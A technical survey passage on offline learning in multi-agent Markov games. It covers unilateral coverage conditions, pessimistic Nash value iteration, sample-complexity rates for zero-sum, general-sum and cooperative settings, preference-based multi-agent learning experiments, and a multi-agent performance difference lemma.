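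The theorem therefore implies that no condition that allows even one departure to be missing from the data can guarantee success in every game. Weaker conditions may still suffice in restricted classes of games, and some later results do require less coverage. Cui and Du also point out that coverage conditions are only partially ordered, so a different condition, neither weaker nor stronger than unilateral coverage, could also be sufficient and minimal.

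Cui and Du's *When are Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games Solvable?*, the published version of the paper, extends the example to any number of actions. Every extra action of the maximizer earns 0 against b1 and b2, and every extra action of the minimizer gives a reward of 1 against a1 and a2, so neither player has a reason to use them. The log contains every cell that involves a1, a2, b1 or b2, except (a2, b1). With ten actions each, it covers 35 of the 100 cells in equal shares, and every algorithm still fails because (a2, b1) is missing. Setting the rewards at all other steps to zero extends the example to longer games.

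### Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration

Cui and Du's algorithm, Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, adapts the single-agent method of working backwards from the last step and subtracting a penalty. The difference is that "pessimistic" means something different for each player. A cautious maximizer assumes that rewards are low, and a cautious minimizer assumes that they are high. The algorithm therefore keeps two value estimates. It splits the log into H parts, one for each step, and at step h it does the following:

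1. It estimates the reward and the transition probabilities for each state s and joint action (a, b) from the data for that step.
2. It computes a penalty Γ_h(s, a, b) of order H/√N, where N is the number of records of that state and joint action.
3. It computes a low estimate Q_low by adding the estimated reward to the average of V_low at the next state and subtracting the penalty. It computes a high estimate Q_high in the same way from V_high, but adds the penalty. It clips both to the range of possible values.
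4. In each state, Q_low is a table with A rows and B columns, which is a one-step zero-sum game. The algorithm finds an equilibrium (π_low, ν_low) of this game, and the value of the equilibrium becomes V_low(s). It does the same with Q_high to get (π_high, ν_high) and V_high(s).

The algorithm outputs π_low for the maximizer and ν_high for the minimizer. It discards the other two policies, although the proof uses them. The computation is efficient because a zero-sum matrix game can be solved as a linear program, and using an approximate equilibrium at each state adds only a proportionate error.

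Suppose the algorithm runs on these two games with unlimited records of the three logged cells, so the penalties on those cells vanish. The missing cell gets a low estimate of 0 and a high estimate of 1, which makes the low table Game 1 and the high table Game 2. The maximizer chooses a1 from the low table, and the minimizer chooses b2 from the high table. The output (a1, b2) has a gap of 0.5 in both games, twice the smallest achievable worst-case gap.

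Pessimism is thus not the best way to hedge between these two games, but it gives each player a safe policy. In both games, a1 earns at least 0.25 against any opponent, and b2 holds any opponent to at most 0.75.

### Where the proof needs the departures

The guarantee for the maximizer compares the value of the game, V*, with the value of π_low against its worst opponent. The proof assumes that the penalties are large enough to make Q_low an underestimate, which happens with high probability. V(π, ν) denotes the value of the policy pair (π, ν) from the start of the game.

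1. π_low earns at least V_low against every opponent. It does so in the low tables because it is an equilibrium policy there, and the true values are no lower.
2. An equilibrium policy π* of the true game earns at least V* against every opponent. One such opponent is the discarded policy ν_low, so V* ≤ V(π*, ν_low).
3. The shortfall of π_low is therefore at most V(π*, ν_low) − V_low.
4. In each low table, π_low is a best response to ν_low, so π* does no better against ν_low there. This means that V_low is at least the average of Q_low under the pair (π*, ν_low).
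5. At each step, the true value of this pair exceeds Q_low by at most twice the penalty, plus the difference carried over from the next step.

Adding up the steps gives

V* − min_ν V(π_low, ν) ≤ 2 · Σ_h E_{π*, ν_low}[Γ_h(s_h, a_h, b_h)].

In the single-agent bound, the penalty is averaged over the occupancy of the optimal policy, which does not depend on the data. Here the penalty is averaged over the occupancy of the pair (π*, ν_low), and the algorithm computes ν_low from the data. Since ν_low can't be known in advance, the data must cover π* against every possible opponent. The bound for the minimizer has the same form with the pair (π_high, ν*), so the data must also cover ν* against every possible opponent. These two requirements together are called unilateral coverage.

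The dependence on ν_low is a problem because ν_low tends to favor actions with little data. A large penalty makes an entry in the low table small, and the minimizer prefers small entries. For instance, if the true game is Game 2, π* plays a2. The low table is Game 1, where the minimizer plays b1, so the bound puts all its weight on (a2, b1), the one cell without data.

### Judging a log without knowing the equilibrium

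*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) criticizes unilateral coverage as circular. The condition refers to an unknown equilibrium, so one must already know the equilibrium to check whether the data are sufficient to find it. This is a fair objection to using the condition to plan data collection, because without some idea of where the equilibrium lies, the only safe plan is to cover every joint action.

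The objection matters less once the log exists, because Cui and Du's algorithm does not need to know the equilibrium or the coverage coefficient, and its two value estimates can be used to check its output. With high probability, π_low earns at least V_low against every opponent, and ν_high holds every opponent to at most V_high. The gap of the output is therefore at most V_high − V_low at the start of the game, a bound that anyone can compute from the log.

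For the log of the two games, this difference is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, which equals the true gap. For the log in which a1 always earns the maximum reward of 1, both estimates approach 1 as the data grow, so we can use the check to confirm an equilibrium even though departures are missing from the log. Under unilateral coverage, the difference shrinks at the same rate as the error bound.

*Pessimistic Minimax Learning for Public-Private Information Games under Unilateral Coverage* (2026) extends the unilateral coverage condition to zero-sum games in which the players have different information. Changing what the players know can change the equilibrium, and therefore which departures from it the data must cover.

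### From penalties to rates

Let C* now be the unilateral coefficient, taken at whichever equilibrium makes it smallest. Each step has n/H episodes of data, so a cell with data share μ_h(s, a, b) has about n·μ_h(s, a, b)/H records, and its penalty is of order √(H³/(n·μ_h(s, a, b))). Averaging over the occupancy d_h of the pair (π*, ν_low) and using d_h ≤ C*·μ_h gives a sum of terms of the form

√(C* · H³ · d_h(s, a, b) / n).

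The sum has up to SAB terms at each step, so by Cauchy–Schwarz it is at most √(C*SABH⁵/n). The minimizer's error has the same bound, so the whole gap is of this order, up to logarithmic factors.

The sharper version replaces H⁵ with H³. It uses the two improvements that Xie and colleagues developed for a single agent, variance-based penalties and a reference value function. Games require two additions:

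- The new low estimate is never allowed to fall below the reference estimate, and the new high estimate never to rise above its own reference. This keeps the true value of π_low above both low estimates, so errors in the reference limit errors in the variance.
- The resulting bound on the error x contains x itself. Up to constants and logarithms it has the form x ≤ R√x + R, where R = √(C*SABH³/n). Solving for x shows that it is of order R once R is below 1.

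The table below lists the results without constants and logarithms. In the row for all-policy coverage, m is the smallest share of the data that any pair of state and joint action has at any step.

| Setting | Error after n episodes |
|---|---|
| Unilateral coverage, Hoeffding penalty | √(C*SABH⁵/n) |
| Unilateral coverage, variance (Bernstein) penalty | √(C*SABH³/n) |
| Turn-based game, variance penalty | √(C*SH³/n) |
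| All-policy coverage, variance penalty | √(H³/(m·n)) |
| Single-agent lower bound | √(C*SH³/n) |

The single-agent lower bound applies to games because an MDP is a game in which one player has only one action. The variance-penalty rate for games therefore has the best possible dependence on C*, S and H, and differs from the lower bound only in the factor AB.

The sharper rate requires a minimum number of episodes, or burn-in, which Cui and Du give as C*SABH⁴, or 160,000 × C*SAB at H = 20. The true requirement may be higher. In their appendix, correcting the reference values adds an error of order √(C*SABH⁴·e/n), where e is the error of the simpler algorithm. This is smaller than the main error only when e is below 1/H. Since e is of order √(C*SABH⁵/n), that requires about C*SABH⁷ episodes, or 1.3 billion × C*SAB at H = 20.

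C* can also differ between the two settings even when the formulas look similar. For a single agent, C* equals 1 if an optimal policy collected the data. In a game with a deterministic equilibrium, the data must cover the A + B − 1 action pairs that can occur in the first state when at most one player departs from the equilibrium. Each pair needs a data share of at least 1/C*, so C* is at least A + B − 1, which is 19 when each player has ten actions. If the data came from two experts who always played the equilibrium, C* would be infinite, although a learner could still succeed by copying them, but only if it knew they were experts.

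### Why mixed equilibria cost a factor of AB

The factor AB comes from the number of terms in the Cauchy–Schwarz step. A single-agent sum has at most S terms per step because the optimal policy can be deterministic, but an equilibrium may have to be mixed, meaning that the players randomize. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows heads or tails, and the maximizer wins if they match. A predictable player would lose every time, so both have to choose heads or tails with equal probability. When π* and ν_low both randomize over all their actions, their occupancy covers all AB action pairs in each state, and the sum has SAB terms per step.

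In a turn-based game, one player sees the other's move before choosing, so neither player needs to randomize and a deterministic equilibrium always exists. The games that the algorithm solves with its low and high estimates also have deterministic equilibria, so ν_low is deterministic too. Each state then contributes one term instead of AB, and the rate matches the lower bound.

Turn-based games still need unilateral coverage. Cui and Du note that their two-game example also applies when players take turns, so turn-taking reduces the amount of data needed but not the range of joint actions the data must cover.

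Under all-policy coverage, the error bound still depends on AB, even though AB does not appear in the formula. The smallest data share m is at most 1/(SAB), so the bound is at least √(SABH³/n). Cui and Du show that this rate is also optimal.

With ten actions per player, the factor AB means that the same error bound requires 100 times as many episodes. Cui and Du left open whether this factor is necessary, and later work showed that it can be avoided.

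### The same condition with linear features

In *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022) reached similar conclusions at almost the same time for games with too many states to list. They extended the linear MDP to games, using d known features φ(s, a, b) of the state and joint action. Like Cui and Du's algorithm, theirs computes a low and a high estimate and solves a matrix game at each state. It fits the estimates by linear regression and uses the penalty from Jin and colleagues' linear single-agent method, β·√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ).

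Their coverage condition is low "relative uncertainty". For an equilibrium (π*, ν*), the relative uncertainty RU is the larger of two quantities:

- the highest value of Σ_h E[√(φᵀΛ_h⁻¹φ)] when the maximizer plays π* and the minimizer plays anything;
- the highest value of the same sum when the minimizer plays ν* and the maximizer plays anything.

If there are several equilibria, RU is the smallest value among them. The gap of the algorithm's output is at most 4β·RU, where β is of order dH. If the data cover the feature directions that departures from equilibrium use, this gap is at most of order d^(3/2)·H²/√n with n episodes of data.

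In a one-step game with a separate feature for each joint action and a deterministic equilibrium, RU is 1/√(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of records for any joint action among the equilibrium and the departures from it.

The linear bound is useful when d is small. In a tabular game, d = SAB, and the bound exceeds Cui and Du's by a factor of about SAB·√H, or about 1,100 with 10 states, 5 actions per player and H = 20.

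Zhong and colleagues also prove that covering the equilibrium alone is insufficient, using two games with three actions per player and rewards between −1 and 1. The log contains only (a2, b2), the equilibrium of one game, and (a3, b3), the equilibrium of the other. Both have reward 0. For any output, the gaps in the two games add up to at least 2, so one of them is at least 1. Cui and Du's example shows that a single missing departure is enough to cause failure, but Zhong and colleagues' example cannot show this because its log lacks all four departures from each equilibrium.

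Zhong and colleagues prove a separate lower bound to support their claim that the condition is necessary. For any algorithm, there are a linear game and a dataset for which the expected gap is at least a constant times RU. The upper bound therefore has the right dependence on the data, up to the factor β.

This lower bound is weaker evidence than it seems that games need more coverage than single-agent problems. The proof uses games in which only the maximizer's first action affects the outcome, so they are effectively single-agent problems. It also assumes that the departures from the two candidate equilibria have similar numbers of records. It shows that the error cannot shrink faster than RU on such data, but it does not address the case where one departure is rare and the rest are common. Cui and Du raise the related objection that Zhong and colleagues do not rule out every weaker condition.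 The two-by-two games are therefore the main evidence that, in the worst case, the data must cover every departure.

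## 2022 to 2024: sharper rates for competitive and general-sum games

Cui and Du's January 2022 bound for zero-sum games contains the factor AB, the number of joint actions. With many players, such a factor makes a bound too large to be useful, since five players with ten actions each have 100,000 joint actions. In June 2022, Cui and Du replaced the product of the action counts with their sum, which is 50 in this example. Other papers then found the best possible rate for two players and extended the theory to large state spaces and preference data. In the worst case, the data must still cover departures from equilibrium, and most of the algorithms take too long to run with more than two players.

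### One penalty for a whole strategy

The factor AB comes from adding up separate margins of error. Suppose two players with ten actions each choose uniformly at random, and the log has 100 records of each of the 100 joint actions in one state. By Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, the average reward of each joint action has a margin of error of 0.14. A learner that subtracts this margin from every joint action's average also lowers its estimate of the strategy pair's value by 0.14. But that estimate averages all 10,000 records, and its margin is only 0.014 because the errors for different joint actions mostly cancel. The margins differ by a factor of √(AB) = 10, so subtracting a separate margin for each joint action requires AB = 100 times as many records for the same precision.

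Cui and Du therefore put the confidence interval on the strategy pair. Leaving out constants and minor terms, the two kinds of penalty for policies π and ν in state s are:

- one penalty per joint action: H · Σ π(a)ν(b) / √n(s, a, b)
- one penalty for the whole strategy: H · √(L · Σ π(a)²ν(b)² / n(s, a, b))

Here n(s, a, b) is the number of records, and the sums run over the joint actions in the log. L widens the interval so that it holds for every strategy pair the learner might consider. Players can randomize in infinitely many ways, but a finite grid of strategies comes close to all of them, so L is the logarithm of the grid's size, which is about A + B.

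Unilateral coverage with coefficient C means that n(s, a, b) is roughly at least n · d(s)π(a)ν(b)/C, where d(s) is the probability of reaching state s. Substituting this into the whole-strategy penalty gives at most H · √(C(A + B)/(n · d(s))), because the remaining probabilities sum to one. Averaging over states and adding up the H steps gives an error of

√(H⁴S(A + B)C/n).

L is smaller if the learner knows that the equilibrium belongs to a restricted class. In turn-based games, for example, the learner needs to consider only the AB deterministic strategy pairs per state, so L is only logarithmic and the error is √(H⁴SC/n). If the class contains no equilibrium, the output's guarantee is relative to the best strategy in the class, after allowing for how well the data cover it.

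### The best rate for two players

The new penalty is not linear in the players' strategies, so a linear program can no longer find a saddle point of the game at each state. Cui and Du's algorithm instead chooses the maximizer's strategy that gives the highest low value against the opponent's most damaging response. Because the low value is concave in each player's strategy, that response is always a single action. The worst case over the opponent's B actions is then a concave function of the maximizer's strategy, which gradient methods can maximize efficiently. The algorithm finds the minimizer's strategy by solving the mirror-image problem.

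The horizon factor is H⁴, worse than the earlier H³, because the penalty does not use the observed variance. Cui and Du expected a variance-based penalty to fix this.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, obtained the better factor for both actions and horizon with a simpler algorithm for discounted games. Like Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, it keeps a low and a high Q-table and solves a matrix game at every state of each, so it is tractable. But it estimates the transition probabilities from the whole log, without splitting it or using reference value functions. The low table starts at 0 and the high one at 1/(1 − γ). The algorithm updates both tables with variance-based penalties for about log(n/(1 − γ))/log(1/γ) rounds, instead of working backwards from a last step. For n = 1 million samples and γ = 0.9, this is 153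 rounds.

This algorithm has one penalty per joint action, but a small change to the January 2022 proof avoids the factor AB. The original proof pairs the equilibrium policy π* with ν_low, which may randomize over all B actions. The change replaces ν_low with a policy that plays, at each state, the single action that is worst for π* in the low table. The pair then reaches at most A joint actions per state, so the sum of penalties has SA terms instead of SAB. The minimizer's side has SB terms, for a total of S(A + B).

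The same trick helps much less in games with more players. If one of five players deviates to a fixed action, the other four may still randomize over 10,000 combinations of actions. Penalizing whole strategies is therefore much more valuable with many players than with two.

Yan and colleagues' method needs C*S(A + B)/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples for an error of ε, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound holds at every level of accuracy, without the burn-in that Cui and Du's variance-based method required.

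C* here is a clipped version of the unilateral coefficient. In each density ratio, it replaces an occupancy above 1/(S(A + B)) with that value. With 100 states and ten actions per player, the cap is 0.0005, so a cell with an occupancy of 0.01 and a data share of 0.001 has a ratio of 0.5 instead of 10. Clipping does not weaken the bound. Ignoring horizon factors, a cell with a data share of at least 1/(C*S(A + B)) contributes at most its occupancy times √(C*S(A + B)/n). Occupancies sum to one, so all such cells together contribute no more than the bound already allows.

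The unclipped coefficient is always at least the larger of A and B. In a one-state game, for example, each of the maximizer's A possible deviations puts all its weight on a different row of the table, and some row has at most 1/A of the data. The clipped coefficient can be as low as 2AB/(S(A + B)), which is 0.1 in the example with 100 states.

Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their sample count up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a family of games that differ in a hidden string of bits, one for each action of the player with more actions, and bounds how reliably any learner can recover the bits. The factor A + B is therefore unavoidable in two-player competitive games when coverage is measured by the clipped coefficient. The best rate in terms of the ordinary coefficient could be lower.

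The next table compares the factors in the sample counts, leaving out constants, S and the coverage coefficient. It treats the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) as equivalent to H.

| Method | Factor | Value for H = 20 and ten actions per player |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022, variance penalty per joint action | H³AB | 800,000 |
| June 2022, penalty per strategy | H⁴(A + B) | 3,200,000 |
| Yan and colleagues' algorithm | H³(A + B) | 160,000 |
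| Single agent | H³ | 8,000 |

At this size, the June 2022 bound is four times worse than the January one once the latter's burn-in is over. The June bound is better when each player has more than 2H actions. Even the best rate for games requires 20 times as much data as the single-agent rate with the same coefficient.

### More than two players

In a general-sum game, a player cannot simply prepare for the worst opponent, because the other players pursue their own rewards. Cui and Du's algorithm for these games computes an upper bound on each joint policy's equilibrium gap. For each player, it takes a high estimate of what the player could earn by switching to their best alternative policy and subtracts a low estimate of what they earn under the joint policy. The sum of these differences is the bound, and the algorithm returns the joint policy with the smallest bound. Cui and Du believed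 this was the first use of optimistic estimates in offline reinforcement learning.

If A_j is the number of actions of player j, the error is of order

N · √(H⁴S² · (Σ_j A_j) · C/n).

For five players with ten actions each, the sum of the action counts is 50. Using one penalty per joint action would replace that sum with the number of joint actions, 100,000, and the same bound would require 2,000 times as much data.

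The bound is still worse than for a single agent. The factor S² replaces S because each candidate policy has its own next-step values and the confidence intervals must hold for all of them, whereas the zero-sum algorithm has only one set. The factor N appears because the gap sums the gains of all players, so the data needed for a given total gap grow faster than linearly in the number of players. Cui and Du include this factor in their theorem but omit it from the rate they quote.

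The coefficient C can also grow exponentially with the number of players. If the equilibrium is deterministic and the joint actions in the log are uniformly distributed, C is 100,000 in the five-player example. If the log contains only the equilibrium and the unilateral departures from it, in equal shares, C is 46. The bound is therefore moderate only when the data are already concentrated on the equilibrium and these departures. Cui and Du explain that their result doesn't contradict Rubinstein's exponential lower bound for learning Nash equilibria because a log with good unilateral coverage contains information about where the equilibrium is.

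The algorithm can evaluate any one joint policy efficiently, but in the worst case it has to try them all to find the best. This is expected, because finding even an approximate Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game is already computationally hard when all the rewards are known.

### Large state spaces and the need for high estimates

Zhang and colleagues extended gap minimization in 2023 to games with too many states to list. The learner has a class of candidate Q-functions for each player and a class of joint policies. For each policy, it keeps the functions whose Bellman error on the data is small enough to be plausible. The highest and lowest values that these functions predict at the start of the game are V_high and V_low. The estimated gap of a joint policy π is

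max over players i and departures π′ of [V_high,i(π′) − V_low,i(π)],

and the algorithm returns the policy that minimizes it.

A single agent needs only low estimates, but a gap is a difference between two quantities, so a safe upper bound on it needs a high estimate of the first and a low estimate of the one subtracted. The two zero-sum games whose shared log lacks only (a2, b1) show what goes wrong without both estimates.

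Suppose the learner uses low estimates of each player's payoffs. At (a1, b1), it assigns the maximizer's departure to a2 a reward of 0, the lowest possible. At (a2, b2), it assigns the minimizer's departure to b1 a reward of 1, the worst possible for the minimizer. Both pairs then appear to be equilibria with a gap of zero, although each has a gap of 0.75 in one of the two games. If the learner instead uses high estimates for the departures, both pairs get an estimated gap of 0.75.

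The method handles Nash, coarse correlated and correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by changing its action after seeing the one the shared signal recommends to it. Only the set of departures π′ in the formula differs between the three.

If the function classes satisfy realizability and completeness, the error for a Nash equilibrium is of order

(V_max/(1 − γ)) · √(C · log(|F||Π|)/n),

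where V_max is the largest possible total reward, and |F| and |Π| are the numbers of candidate functions and policies, including departures. C is the largest growth in Bellman error between the data and any one-player departure from the equilibrium. The rate is n^(−1/2), as for a single agent. With rewards between 0 and 1, the sample count grows as 1/(1 − γ)⁴, one power more than the best single-agent rate in the tabular case. The guarantee also concerns only departures within the chosen policy class. A player with access to better policies might still gain.

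A Q-function takes the whole joint action as its input, so if the class contains every possible table, log |F| grows exponentially with the number of players. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a version that estimates only state values, for which the corresponding logarithm is about S. It corrects for the difference between the logging policy and the target policy by weighting each record by the ratio of the probabilities they give the logged action. This requires knowing the logging policy, and the error bound now contains the product of an action coefficient and a state coefficient. The bound is smaller than Cui and Du's general-sum bound by a factor of √S but larger by a factor of √H. The action coefficient can still grow exponentially with the number of players. For example, it is 100,000 if the logging policy has five players each choosing uniformly among ten actions and the target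 policy is deterministic.

Neither version is practical to run as it stands, since the learner has to search over all policies and all plausible functions. Zero-sum games are easier because the gap can be taken as the sum of the two players' gains. The value of the current policy pair cancels in that sum, leaving one term that depends only on the maximizer's policy and another that depends only on the minimizer's. The algorithm can then optimize each policy separately, as Cui and Du's zero-sum method does. With general rewards, the values don't cancel, and the algorithm has to choose the players' policies together.

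### When weaker coverage is enough

Zhang and colleagues' main theorem is sharper than the bound above. It requires good data only on the equilibrium and, for each player, on one departure whose high estimate is the highest or close to it. More data on a departure does not help if the learner can already tell that it is unprofitable.

Their example is a zero-sum game with these rewards:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
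|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| a2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The row player maximizes and the column player minimizes. (The paper's text reverses these roles, but then (a1, b1) would not be an equilibrium.) A player who departs from (a1, b1) loses 0.25. The log contains (a1, b1) with probability p₁ and each of the four departures with a much smaller probability p₂.

A bound based on unilateral coverage gives a requirement of about 1/(p₂ε²) samples for an error of ε. But about 1/p₂ samples are enough to show that all four departures are losing moves, since a difference of 0.25 is easy to detect. After that, only the precision at (a1, b1) matters, so the requirement falls to the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, this is 20,000 samples instead of 10 million, ignoring constants and logarithms.

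This is compatible with the result that no condition weaker than unilateral coverage is enough in every game. That result is about the worst case, and in this example every departure has some records, so unilateral coverage holds with a coefficient of 1/p₂ = 1,000. The example shows that a large coefficient can do little harm. A departure with no records is harmless only if something else limits its high estimate, such as a cap on rewards or a restrictive function class.

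In the two games with the same log, the missing cell could give either player the best possible outcome, so its high estimate makes it the most attractive departure. More data never narrow its interval, and Zhang and colleagues' bound stays large, as the impossibility result requires. They describe their condition as never stricter than unilateral coverage and equivalent to it in the worst case.

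### Coarse correlated equilibria

An algorithm can avoid the computational problem by finding a coarse correlated equilibrium instead, which takes polynomial time for a known game. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) did this for learners that explore. Its algorithm gives each player a table of optimistic values, with upper bounds for the maximizer and lower bounds for the minimizer. The two tables no longer describe a zero-sum game, so a Nash equilibrium becomes hard to find, but the proof needs only a coarse correlated equilibrium. One difficulty is that a small change in the tables can change this equilibrium abruptly.

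*Pessimistic Offline Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Agents*, from 2021, applied the idea to fixed data. It computes a lower bound on each agent's value, then uses these bounds as payoffs in a game and solves for a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is fast, but low estimates alone can make a bad policy look stable, as happens with the shared log. The paper's stated theorem is a lower bound for two-agent zero-sum games.

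Cui and Du in 2022 and Zhang and colleagues in 2023 both listed finding an efficient offline algorithm for correlated and coarse correlated equilibria as an open problem. Two papers from 2026 solve special cases. One of them, *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, gives an algorithm for games with linear features that runs in quasi-polynomial time (slightly more than polynomial). The algorithm needs only unilateral coverage and finds a coarse correlated equilibrium by running a no-regret learning rule at each step of the game. The paper's methods for Nash equilibria are intractable.

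That algorithm also tolerates an adversary who has altered a fraction ε of the data, but its error then includes a term of order √ε that more data cannot remove. When the data cover all feature directions, the paper's Nash method reduces this term to nearly order ε. For 1% corruption, the factors are 0.1 and about 0.01. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* proves an n^(−1/2) rate for reaching a coarse correlated equilibrium with simple updates that each player makes separately, but only in one-step games with a KL penalty. It proves a 1/n rate for Nash equilibria of these games.

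### Preference data

*Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers logs without rewards. Each record contains two trajectories and, for every agent, a label showing which one that agent prefers. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an agent prefers a trajectory rises with the difference between its total reward and the other trajectory's. The learner has to infer the rewards from these comparisons before it can look for an equilibrium.

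The theory for ordinary rewards carries over to preferences. For a single agent, preferences over trajectories that cover one good policy are enough. For multiple agents with linear features, however, the paper gives two games whose equilibria both appear in the log, yet every output has a gap of at least 0.5 in one of them. Unilateral coverage is again sufficient. The multi-agent algorithm minimizes an estimated gap, as Cui and Du's does, and its error falls as n^(−1/2) when the data cover the relevant feature directions. It is not computationally efficient, so the experiments use a different algorithm.

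The practical method trains a neural network to predict rewards from the preferences and a second network to imitate the logged behavior. It then trains the agents to maximize the predicted reward plus β times the log-probability of their actions under the imitation network. The log-probability term provides pessimism by penalizing actions that are rare in the data. The agents learn with a value-decomposition network, which represents the team's value as a sum of one value per agent.

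The experiment compares four datasets. The expert agents trained online until they stopped improving, and the rookies are earlier versions of them. "Unilateral" trajectories combine experts with a single rookie. The datasets have 38,400 trajectories each, or 960 for Overcooked, a cooking game for two players. A simulated judge supplied the preferences. In Spread, agents have to occupy different landmarks without colliding, and in Reference each agent has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows. The average returns were:

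| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.16 | −18.89 | 238.89 ± 3.50 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.03 | −18.80 | 221.80 ± 26.66 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −20.98 | −18.80 | 35.26 ± 55.19 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.01 | −28.97 | 3.36 ± 7.19 |

Comparing Mix-Unilateral with Mix-Expert isolates the effect of the unilateral trajectories, which is large in Overcooked and absent in the other two columns. In Reference, adding random trajectories to the expert data was enough for the full improvement. In a fourth task, where three predators chase a prey, data quality mattered more than diversity.

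Tests with two other learning algorithms gave mixed support. In Overcooked, a multi-agent version of batch-constrained Q-learning scored 50 with Mix-Expert and 215 with Mix-Unilateral. A multi-agent version of implicit Q-learning scored zero with both, and 17 with the diversified data.

The experiment does not directly test whether unilateral coverage is necessary, though the paper presents these results as confirmation that it is. All four tasks are cooperative, including the chase, where the prey follows a fixed policy. The experiment measures team returns rather than equilibrium gaps. A team looking for its best joint policy does not need data on unilateral deviations to check for an equilibrium, as competing players do.

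A more likely explanation, at least in Reference, is that comparisons between similar expert trajectories contain little information about rewards. The mean squared error between standardized predicted and true rewards there was 2.33 with Pure-Expert data and 1.09 with Mix-Expert data, which correspond to correlations of about −0.17 and 0.46. In Overcooked the error was close to 2 for all four datasets, so it cannot explain the differences. The paper notes that rewarding agents for cooking a dish instead of serving it gives almost the same total return but a large error at individual steps.

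The evidence for pessimism is clearer. With the diversified data, the return in Overcooked was 0 at β = 0, about 150 at β = 1 and 239 at β = 10. In the chase, the return rose from 4 at β = 0 to 29 at β = 10.

The method did not scale well with the number of agents. In Spread with four agents, the return per agent was −31.1 with Mix-Unilateral data, compared with −50.8 for random play. With seven agents, it was −25.5, worse than random play at −23.6.

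## 2023: a pessimistic policy optimizer for cooperative teams

A cooperative team can learn from data that would not be enough for two opponents. To see why, take the log from Cui and Du's two zero-sum games, but let both players receive the same reward:

| | b1 | b2 |
|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| a2 | no records | 0.75 |

Opponents could not find an equilibrium from this log. In a team, a single learner chooses both policies, so if it chooses (a2, b2), the missing reward does not affect what the team receives.

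A pessimistic learner treats the missing reward as 0 and picks (a2, b2), which earns 0.75. No other pair in the log does better, but the guarantee does not extend to the missing cell. If (a2, b1) is worth 1, the team falls 0.25 short of the optimum, and the output isn't an equilibrium because agent 2 could raise the reward by switching to b1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a team that played (a2, b1) a quarter of the time and (a2, b2) otherwise would fall at most 0.1875 short. But it would earn only 0.5625 if the missing reward were 0.

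The same difference appears in the proofs. The zero-sum bound involves an opponent that depends on the data, which a team doesn't have. The learner needs a pessimistic estimate of only the value of the joint policy it returns, and that policy is compared with a fixed target policy. Single-policy coverage is therefore enough, as it is for a single agent.

Statistically, then, a team is one agent with A^N actions. The remaining difficulty is computational, because a softmax update over joint actions would adjust all A^N probabilities in every state. The multi-agent PPO of Zhao and colleagues replaces this update with N smaller updates, one for each agent.

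### Policies that respond to earlier agents

The algorithm puts the agents in a fixed order and lets each of them see the actions of those before it. The joint policy is

π(a | s) = π_1(a_1 | s) · π_2(a_2 | s, a_1) · … · π_N(a_N | s, a_1, …, a_{N−1}).

By the chain rule of probability, every joint policy has this form, including correlated ones. In the earlier game, two agents earn 2 if their actions differ and 0 if they match. Agent 1 can choose its action by flipping a coin and agent 2 can choose the opposite action, so the team always earns 2 while using both optimal plans. To always earn 2, independent agents must settle on one of the plans. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this the XOR game and argues that ordered policies can learn much more diverse behaviors.

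*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024) notes that choosing actions in order also makes the search grow with the sum of the action set sizes instead of their product. Ten agents with five actions each compare 50 options in total. This reduction does not extend to storing the policy. Agent 10 needs a response to each of the 5⁹ combinations of earlier actions, and full tables for all ten agents would have 12,207,030 entries per state, more than the joint policy itself. The method therefore needs a compact formula for each agent's policy.

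Each agent also needs its own value function. For agent m, Q_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) is the expected discounted reward when agents 1 to m take the given actions and the others follow the current policy, as everyone does from the next step on. In symbols,

Q_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) = E[Q^π(s, a_1, …, a_N)], with a_{m+1}, …, a_N drawn from π.

For the last agent, this is the ordinary Q-function of the joint action. With no actions given, it is the state value, Q_0(s) = V^π(s).

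### The multi-agent performance difference lemma

The lemma splits the shortfall of a joint policy into one part for each agent. Its starting point is a standard single-agent identity. If π* is the target and π the current policy, then

J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)],

where the expectation runs over the states and joint actions that π* visits. The difference inside is the advantage of the joint action a. Since Q_N is Q^π and Q_0 is V^π, the advantage is equal to a telescoping sum:

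Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s) = Σ_m [Q_m(s, a_1, …, a_m) − Q_{m−1}(s, a_1, …, a_{m−1})].

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved this decomposition for every cooperative Markov game, without assuming that the reward splits into separate contributions. The final step uses the fact that Q_{m−1} is the average of Q_m over agent m's current policy. Substituting this gives the lemma of Zhao and colleagues:

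J(π*) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_m E[Σ_{a_m} (π*_m − π_m)(a_m | s, a_1, …, a_{m−1}) · Q_m(s, a_1, …, a_m)].

Here the state and the earlier agents' actions come from π*. Agent m's term is the gain from replacing its current policy with its target policy when the earlier agents have switched and the later ones have not.

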